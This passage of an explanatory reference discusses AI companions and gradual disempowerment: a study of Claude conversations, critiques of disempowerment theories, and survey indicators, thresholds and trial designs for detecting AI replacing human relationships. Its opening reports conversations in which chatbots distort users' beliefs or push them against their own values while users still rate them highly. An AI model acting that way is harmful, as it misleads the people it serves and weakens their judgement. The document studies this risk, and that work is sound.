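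These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The study probably undercounts signs of actual harm, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. It also covers only one product and examines each conversation separately, so it can't show how someone's judgement changes over a year.

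Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but people who had adopted false beliefs remained pleased. This is the best evidence for Kulveit's suspicion that disempowerment can feel fine, but it covers only individuals. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was due to a change in Claude's behaviour, in who was using it, or in users' willingness to discuss personal problems.

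None of this measures a society's control over its future, because the study's definition of disempowerment covers only a person's own beliefs, values and actions. The researchers give the example of someone who values deep friendships but can't sustain them because of other people's priorities, and they don't count that person as disempowered. Gordon-Craig, whose friend began confiding in ChatGPT, closely matches this example. A whole country of people like her could show no disempowerment under this definition. AI could also mislead many people in different directions, which would count as disempowerment, without changing who governs them.

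### Would people push back?

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will find it harder to organise as states use AI to shape culture and to detect unrest before it spreads. Weaker ties could make organising harder still, because people often join a campaign when a friend asks them to. But the #keep4o campaign began within hours among people who mostly didn't need to know one another. It is less clear that strangers would support one another through a long strike, in which they would lose wages.

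Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the social mechanisms that could stop it. He says these accounts extrapolate technical trends and include only feedback that makes matters worse. They contain little about how people interpret AI, form movements and come into conflict, and they assume much the same path in the United States, China and the European Union. He points to the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike demanded limits on AI.

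Jedlička expects AI relationships to strengthen both sides of such a conflict. Some people would defend the systems they had bonded with. Others might rebel against AI carers and advisers that they felt were limiting their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. This could lead to a political struggle between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", with different outcomes in different countries.

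The critique identifies a serious gap. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains that resistance might fail because companies can use their profits from AI to influence politics and culture, but it doesn't explain when resistance would succeed. Neither does Jedlička, who accepts that disempowerment remains possible and that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. His examples show that people resist new technology, but not that they keep control of it.

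China's rules on AI companions are a more recent example of pushback, but they also illustrate a problem that *Gradual Disempowerment* calls "shifting the burden". A state that protects people from AI-driven culture gains more power over that culture, so people depend more on the state acting in their interest. The stated purposes of China's rules include national security.

### Would weaker ties matter on their own?

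*Memetic Capture* (2026) holds that disempowerment starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that social media has already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions through similar mechanisms. Its only source for this is from 2014, too early to support such a broad claim. The sequence could also run the other way, with people losing their jobs first and then turning to AI for company.

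If AI companions become common but people keep their jobs and votes, they would still control their society, though it might be sadder and perhaps worse governed. Governments would still need their taxes, and employers would still need their work. People might vote less, as Americans did after television arrived, and fewer might go to meetings. But lonely nurses could still strike, and Sweden has high trust even though an unusually large share of its people live alone.

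People could lose control over their society even if their friendships stay strong, if AI does most paid work and runs much of the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this situation to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can ignore citizens because they don't need their taxes. Close friendships could comfort people but wouldn't make the government need them again. Weaker ties are therefore neither enough to cause disempowerment nor necessary for it.

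Weaker human ties could matter a great deal during the transition, when governments and employers would still need people but need them less each year. People would have a limited time to secure their position through votes, strikes and new laws. They would have to act together, so a modest loss of trust or organisation could harm them more than it would today. This is an inference from the theory, and no study has tested it.

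AI could also weaken people's influence over their culture even if they keep all their friends. Someone who goes out every night but gets all their news and opinions from one AI system adds to the shift that worries Kulveit, while a widower who talks to Replika about football every evening hardly adds to it. A drop in time spent with friends would therefore be a poor measure of how much influence people have lost.

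## Which measurements would reveal a large shift in relationships early?

The earliest sign would probably be a change in whom people turn to first with a personal problem. A fall in the share of people who socialise on a given day might come next. Marriages and births, which governments record most completely, would take years to change. Existing surveys would give poor early warning. The American Time Use Survey would probably miss a one-year fall in socialising time of less than four or five minutes a day (about an eighth of the total). Official survey questions about AI companionship are new and may not be repeated.

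### What makes a good indicator?

A leading indicator moves before the change one wants to detect, and a lagging indicator moves only afterwards. An early-warning measure should pass five tests:

- It moves early. A slump in dating would reduce the number of new couples long before it reduced births.
- It responds to the change in question. Solitary dinners do well here, because they became more common in the French trial when people talked to a chatbot every day.
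- It separates AI from other causes. Socialising was falling before ChatGPT, so a further fall proves little unless researchers also know who uses AI.
- It comes out often enough for someone to act on it.
- It is hard to game. A company could halve its reported share of companionship chats by relabelling some of them as coaching.

No measurement passes all five tests. Birth counts are very hard to fake, but they change late and for many reasons. Companies could release usage data daily, but they decide what to count and when to publish it.

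Chatbot use is the easiest thing to track, and it can change fast. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. About the same share (19.8 percent) had received professional counselling. But these figures don't measure whether chatbots are replacing help from people.

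The wording of survey questions also has to stay fixed. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their 2,028 British participants before the trial, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 percent did so weekly. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, has recommended that household surveys share one definition of AI. A shared definition would help, but researchers would also have to agree on which uses to count and how frequent they must be.

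Asking people how chatbots have affected them is easy but unreliable. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), a poll of 504 American adults, 16 percent said chatbots had worsened their sense of connection and 10 percent said chatbots had improved it. Like Pew's similar question, this poll may miss small losses that users don't notice, and someone whose friend has stopped calling may not know that a chatbot is the reason.

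### What existing surveys can show

The American Time Use Survey is the best regular record of in-person contact in the United States, and each year's results come out the following summer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sometimes adds extra questions to the survey, but the latest ones it lists are about leave and flexible working, not AI.

The General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, covers trust and, in some years, whether people have a steady partner. It usually takes place every two years. In 2024, 3,309 people completed the main survey, a response rate of 44.6 percent, according to NORC. Questions about social networks were in a follow-on survey, which 1,065 of them completed in 2025. NORC's *What's New in 2024* lists internet use and attitudes to technology among the topics, but not AI companionship.

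Recent trends in the General Social Survey are harder to interpret because its methods changed. Interviewers traditionally questioned people face to face, but the survey moved online in 2021 because of the pandemic and has since mixed face-to-face, web and phone interviews. NORC, which runs the survey, asks researchers to warn readers that changes in the results since 2021 may partly reflect the new methods.

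A change in survey method can look like a change in trust. The share of Americans who said most people can be trusted was 34 percent in 2018, and a December 2025 news story in NORC's *Media Coverage Highlights* (2026) put it at about a quarter. Taken at face value, trust fell by about 9 percentage points in a few years, after falling by 12 in the previous 46 years. Some of the recent drop could be real, but people may also give blunter answers to a screen than to an interviewer. The share of people aged 25 to 54 without a steady partner rose from 20 percent in 1986 to 30 percent in a survey reported in early 2022, but that increase is hard to interpret for the same reason.

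England's figures have a similar break in October 2025, when the British government's culture department (DCMS) replaced its Community Life Survey with a broader one that has yearly results and quarterly updates, according to DCMS's *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026). DCMS also added or changed questions about social connection. It had already changed some questions in the older survey, according to its *Community Life Survey 2024/25 annual publication*.

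Some of the English questions, such as how comfortable people would be leaving their keys with a neighbour, are good practical tests of social capital. But the questions on connection don't allow for AI. One asks how people interact with those they feel connected to, and DCMS offers choices from meeting in person to sharing memes, with no AI option. Another asks whether there is "anyone who you can really count on to listen". Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night might answer yes, and DCMS would report that they had at least one person to count on, so the figure could stay level while chatbots replaced people.

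The most direct official questions come from the US National Center for Health Statistics. Its *Nonsubstantive Change Request* (2026) describes plans to ask adults whether they use a chatbot or companion for emotional support, how long they spend on it and whether they feel understood. The document gives the sample size as 8,000 in one place and 6,000 in another. All respondents would also answer questions about loneliness, social support and isolation, so researchers could compare users with non-users.

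NCHS's *Rapid Surveys System Round 8 Questionnaire* (2025) comes close to the best leading indicator by asking whether people would rather turn to a human or an AI for emotional support. However, the question goes only to some respondents, apparently those who already use AI for emotional support, so it can't give a figure for the whole population. NCHS wants a baseline it can track over time, but says no two rounds in the survey series are alike. The survey also uses commercial online panels, which are faster than the agency's main surveys but more prone to bias.

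International data arrive much later. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) surveys people in many countries on a different theme each year. Researchers finalised the questions for its 2024 round on digital life in August 2023 (ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023)), but ISSP's *Modules by year* lists the data release for summer 2026. The next round on social networks is due in 2027, with final data in August 2029, according to GESIS's *ISSP 2027*. GESIS's *Social Networks* warns that the earlier rounds on this theme, in 1986, 2001 and 2017, don't count as repeats of the same survey.

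The table lists possible indicators in roughly the order in which they would move.

| Indicator | Closest existing source | Frequency | Main gaps | AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom people turn to first for advice | Common Sense Media (ages 9–17), NCHS (adults), company usage data | Irregular | No long series, and companies choose what to publish | Yes |
| In-person contacts per day | American Time Use Survey | Yearly | Records time and company on one day, not the number of contacts | No AI category in published tables |
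| New friendships among teenagers | American Time Use Survey | Yearly | Starts at age 15 and doesn't show which friends are new | No AI category in published tables |
| New couples | General Social Survey | On and off since 1986 | Counts people with partners, not new couples | No AI companionship topic listed for 2024 |
| Group membership | Community and Engagement Survey (volunteering, civic life) | Quarterly and yearly | England only, new series from 2025 | No AI option in its questions on connection |
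| Trust | General Social Survey | Usually every two years | Change of method since 2018 | No AI companionship topic listed for 2024 |
| Marriages | Official registrations | At least yearly | Misses unmarried couples and responds years late | No |
| Births | Official registrations | At least yearly | Responds later still, with many other causes | No |

The measures with the longest records are near the bottom of the table, and AI questions appear only at the top. Surveying the same people every year about their AI use and time with friends would be more useful than adding more indicators.

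### How small a change could a survey detect?

A survey can miss a real change because its results vary by chance. If n people take part each year, the smallest change between two years that it can reliably detect is about

2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

where SD is the standard deviation of their answers. A survey has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of this size at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 8,000 diaries a year and a standard deviation of 90 minutes, the answer would be about 4 minutes of socialising a day.

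The American Time Use Survey had only about 6,100 diaries in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't give a standard deviation for time spent socialising in its main tables, but its other figures allow an estimate. On an average day, 30.4 percent of people socialised, for an average of 115 minutes. Even if each of them had socialised for exactly 115 minutes, the standard deviation across everyone, including those who did none, would be 53 minutes. If the lengths varied about as much as they usually do for such activities, with many short chats and a few long parties, it would be around 80.

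With 6,100 diaries and a standard deviation of 80 minutes, the smallest detectable change is again about 4 minutes. The true figure is somewhat higher because half the interviews cover weekend days, which make up only two sevenths of the week. Correcting for this makes the average less precise and raises the figure to about 4.4 minutes. Other adjustments probably bring it closer to 5. (A reply to Guang, in *Sample of SAS code*, a thread on a data users' forum, explains that an exact calculation needs the 160 sets of weights supplied with the survey.)

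This is a large change compared with anything AI is likely to have caused so far. Average daily time spent socialising has fallen by about half a minute a year, so the survey can't reliably detect even the existing decline from one year to the next. If Americans began spending three minutes a day with AI companions and socialised three minutes less, the survey would probably miss that too. It would need about 100,000 diaries a year to detect a one-minute change.

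The survey has also become less sensitive. Peng and Bauldry had 240,576 diaries from 2003 to 2022, or about 12,000 a year. With 12,000, the smallest detectable change would have been about 3 minutes before correcting for the weekends.

Changes in small groups are even harder to detect. If a tenth of the people surveyed are aged 15 to 24, that group has about 610 people, and the smallest detectable change in its average is about 13 minutes. Pandey puts that average at 35 minutes a day, so it could fall by more than a third in a year before the survey could reliably detect the change.

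Five yearly surveys would probably be enough to reveal a decline in daily socialising that was about one minute a year faster than the old trend. But by the fifth survey, people would already be socialising about four minutes a day less than if the old trend had continued.

Tracking the share of people who socialise at all on a given day, rather than the average minutes spent socialising, would make a shift easier to detect without any extra interviews. The share fell by 8 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, about three times the smallest detectable change of about 2.5 points. The average fell by 6 minutes, less than one and a half times its smallest detectable change. A few very long parties can shift the average, but each person counts only once in the share, however long they socialise.

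Shared meals are another promising measure, because nearly everyone eats every day and people are more likely to remember who was at dinner than how many minutes they spent chatting. *Sharing meals is associated with greater wellbeing* uses the same American diaries to track shared meals back to 2003, and Gallup surveys to compare more than 140 countries since 2022.

Growth in the use of AI for company is easier to detect than its effects on human relationships. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for its 5,119 adults. A second survey of that size would probably detect a rise from 10 to 12 percent in the share who use chatbots for emotional support. Early data are therefore likely to show more people using AI for company but no clear change in human contact, even if AI is causing one.

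### Can a tipping point be seen coming?

Some systems show warning signs shortly before they reach a tipping point. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described several of these signs in the journal *Nature*, drawing on work about ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. The best known is critical slowing down, in which the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Its fluctuations then become larger (rising variance), and each reading becomes more like the one before (rising persistence).

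Suppose flu keeps ten of a choir's usual 40 singers at home one week. Some people skip a poorly attended rehearsal, so a share r of any shortfall carries over to the next week. If r is 0.5, the choir is five singers short the next week and back to normal within about five weeks. If r is 0.9, it is still six short after five weeks. The variance in attendance is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), so it is about four times as large when r is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. At r = 1, the choir never recovers. When people decide whether to come based on last week's turnout, r equals the weight b in the social multiplier.

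A choir secretary with ten years of weekly attendance registers could estimate r to within about 0.07. Yearly national data give much less precise estimates. With ten yearly figures, the margin of error around an r of 0.5 is about 0.5, so a healthy system and one close to tipping could look the same. The American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003, has only 23 yearly figures.

Yearly surveys are also too far apart to catch the warning sign, which would appear and fade between them. Even if 90 percent of a shortfall carried over from each week to the next, less than 1 percent would remain after a year.

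Changes to the survey can also create a false warning. When the number of diaries falls from 12,000 to 6,100, the sampling variance of the national average almost doubles, so the average fluctuates more even if nobody's social life has changed. A steady decline in the average also raises its apparent persistence, because each year resembles the one before.

National averages would hide most tipping. If thousands of friendship groups each collapsed suddenly but at different times, the total would fall smoothly. A drift towards AI companions may also involve no tipping point. Critical slowing down is therefore a poor basis for a national alarm, but it is worth looking for in weekly records from clubs, congregations or sports leagues.

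### How could researchers tell whether AI was the cause?

An indicator can show that relationships are changing, but finding the cause takes a natural experiment or a randomised trial.

China's age limit on virtual partners is one possible natural experiment. Researchers could compare how often 17- and 18-year-olds see friends or start dating. People that age are also leaving school, so researchers would need to measure how much the gap between the two ages changed after the rules took effect. They would first have to check that 18-year-olds used AI partners more than 17-year-olds did, because several large companies closed these features to adults too, and some 17-year-olds will lie about their age.

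Outages are closer to random. If ChatGPT fails at eight on a Tuesday evening, researchers could check whether regular users call or message their friends more than on other Tuesdays, and whether non-users do the same. They would need hourly phone records from people who have agreed to share them. An outage can show what people do when they lose a chatbot for two hours, but someone who waits for it to return might still have drifted away from friends over two years. Users can also switch to Claude or Gemini during an outage.

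A company could learn more by randomizing where it launches a product first. Facebook's staggered launch allowed researchers to compare whole American campuses, but the order wasn't random. An AI company launching a companion with a long memory could randomly choose which towns get it in January and which in July. The delay would do the company little harm, and each town's result would include effects on people who never used the product. But six months may be too short for friendships to change, and rival products would make the difference between towns harder to detect.

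Trials that randomise whole schools or towns can also capture these spillovers, but they need many more people than trials that randomise individuals. Pupils in the same year group share teachers, friends and local events, so 150 of them provide less information than 150 unrelated people. Suppose a trial has 4,500 pupils, the target of the social media trial in Bradford, in 30 year groups of 150, and differences between year groups account for 2 percent of the variation in loneliness. The pupils would then provide only as much information as about 1,130 unrelated people. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 if it randomised pupils individually.

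A school trial would need about 12,500 pupils in 83 year groups to detect an effect of 0.10. Measuring each pupil's loneliness beforehand would reduce that number. The problem is worse for town trials, because few researchers could recruit 80 towns.

The most informative design would randomise twice. Researchers would randomly assign each school or college to have none, a quarter or three quarters of its people asked to take a break from AI, and then randomly choose those people. They could then compare people who kept their chatbots in places where few others stopped with those who kept them in places where most others stopped. If people in the places where most stopped saw more of their friends, that would be a spillover, because their own access to AI had not changed. The trial would also let researchers estimate the social multiplier, without having to give AI companions to teenagers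 who didn't want them.

### A small set of indicators

The following four indicators are this reference's own proposal. One measures where people take their problems, and the other three measure whether people still see and meet one another.

| Indicator | Source | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what people turned to first with their last personal problem | A new yearly question for 10,000 adults | Within two years, AI rises by at least 5 points and friends and family together fall by at least 3 |
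| Share of people who socialise on a given day | American Time Use Survey | Falls by at least 4 points in two years |
| Share of evening meals eaten alone | American Time Use Survey | Rises by at least 2 points more in two years than the earlier trend predicts |
| New friends that teenagers have made since the school year began | A new yearly survey in schools | Set after three years of baseline data |

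The first threshold has two parts because a rise in AI use alone wouldn't show that AI is replacing friends and family. If the new users previously turned to nobody, the share of people who turn to friends and family won't fall, and AI will be a supplement. The survey question should be about the last problem someone actually had, since people may say they prefer a friend but open ChatGPT when they need help at two in the morning.

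The threshold for socialising is a fall of 4 points, from about 30 to 26 percent. This allows for the existing decline, which would lower the share by about 1.6 points in two years without any new cause. Chance alone would produce a fall this large in fewer than one comparison in a hundred, while a true fall of 5 points would have roughly an 85 percent chance of crossing the threshold. The threshold for meals would give a false alarm about once in a hundred comparisons.

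Researchers should publish the thresholds before collecting the data. Otherwise it will be easy to find an alarming change among dozens of measures, age groups and starting years, or to explain one away.

If only one indicator crosses its threshold, researchers should check the survey's methods. If the first indicator and at least one other cross their thresholds within two years, researchers should begin the studies of cause described above. These results shouldn't trigger restrictions on AI companions, because even a real fall in human contact might have another cause. If the share of people who socialised rose by 4 points while many more people turned to AI, that would support the rival view and deserve as much publicity as a fall.

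### False alarms

Even strict thresholds can produce false alarms. If each of four indicators has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm every year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is about one in three. Requiring two indicators to cross their thresholds together makes a false alarm much less likely, unless both crossings have the same cause. Two of the proposed measures come from the same diaries, so a change in how interviewers ask who respondents were with could affect both. A lockdown or a deep recession could push every indicator past its threshold, except perhaps the first.

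Survey faults have misled people before, as the dispute over Americans with no confidants showed. Popular belief can be wrong too, since *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?* found that loneliness fell over twenty years when many people assumed it was rising. A second survey that used a different method or covered a second country would catch many such errors. If both surveys ran at the same time, this would delay the results by less than a year.

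A false alarm could lead a government to take away a comfort that lonely people rely on, while missing a real change could let habits form that are hard to reverse. The thresholds above favour avoiding false alarms, which seems reasonable when crossing them only triggers research that could take years. Someone who thinks the harm would be severe or permanent might prefer lower thresholds.

### Privacy and who would hold the data

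A volunteer panel could provide early warning without researchers reading anyone's chats. Members could share how many minutes they spend with each AI product and at what hours, and keep a diary of the people they see. Because this data wouldn't distinguish a chat about divorce from one about spreadsheets, members could also answer a short weekly question about what they discussed. Chat logs would be the most revealing data, but also the most intimate, since they contain people's affairs, illnesses and quarrels, often with details about friends who never agreed to share anything.

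Removing names doesn't make such data safe. NORC restricted many details in the 2024 General Social Survey or made them less precise, including some about households and religion, because it has become easier to identify people from combinations of answers. A record of when someone talks to a chatbot every night could identify them just as easily.

AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to hold the data, because they have an interest in the result and could change a product or a category without telling anyone. A statistical agency is a better choice. For example, people who work with data from the National Center for Health Statistics face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 if they deliberately disclose identifiable answers. Companies could send the agency usage figures for consenting panel members, and the agency would link the figures to those members' diaries and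 publish only totals.

A government could use a record of who confides in what to influence private life, so the agency that collects it should be independent of the police and of the regulator that sets rules for AI companions. Politics can also interrupt the work, as when the 2025 shutdown stopped the American diaries for six weeks. A university archive could hold a protected copy of the data and run its own smaller survey.

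The General Social Survey, which already exists, could include the first new question. NORC's *Guidelines for Paid Supplements to the GSS 2026* allows outside researchers to pay for extra topics, so a foundation could fund a question about whom people turned to first. Lawmakers could then fund its continuation. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) lists research on the social effects of AI companionship among the matters for Congress to consider. Each year without the question shortens the baseline, and researchers can't reconstruct the missing years later by asking people whom they used to confide in.
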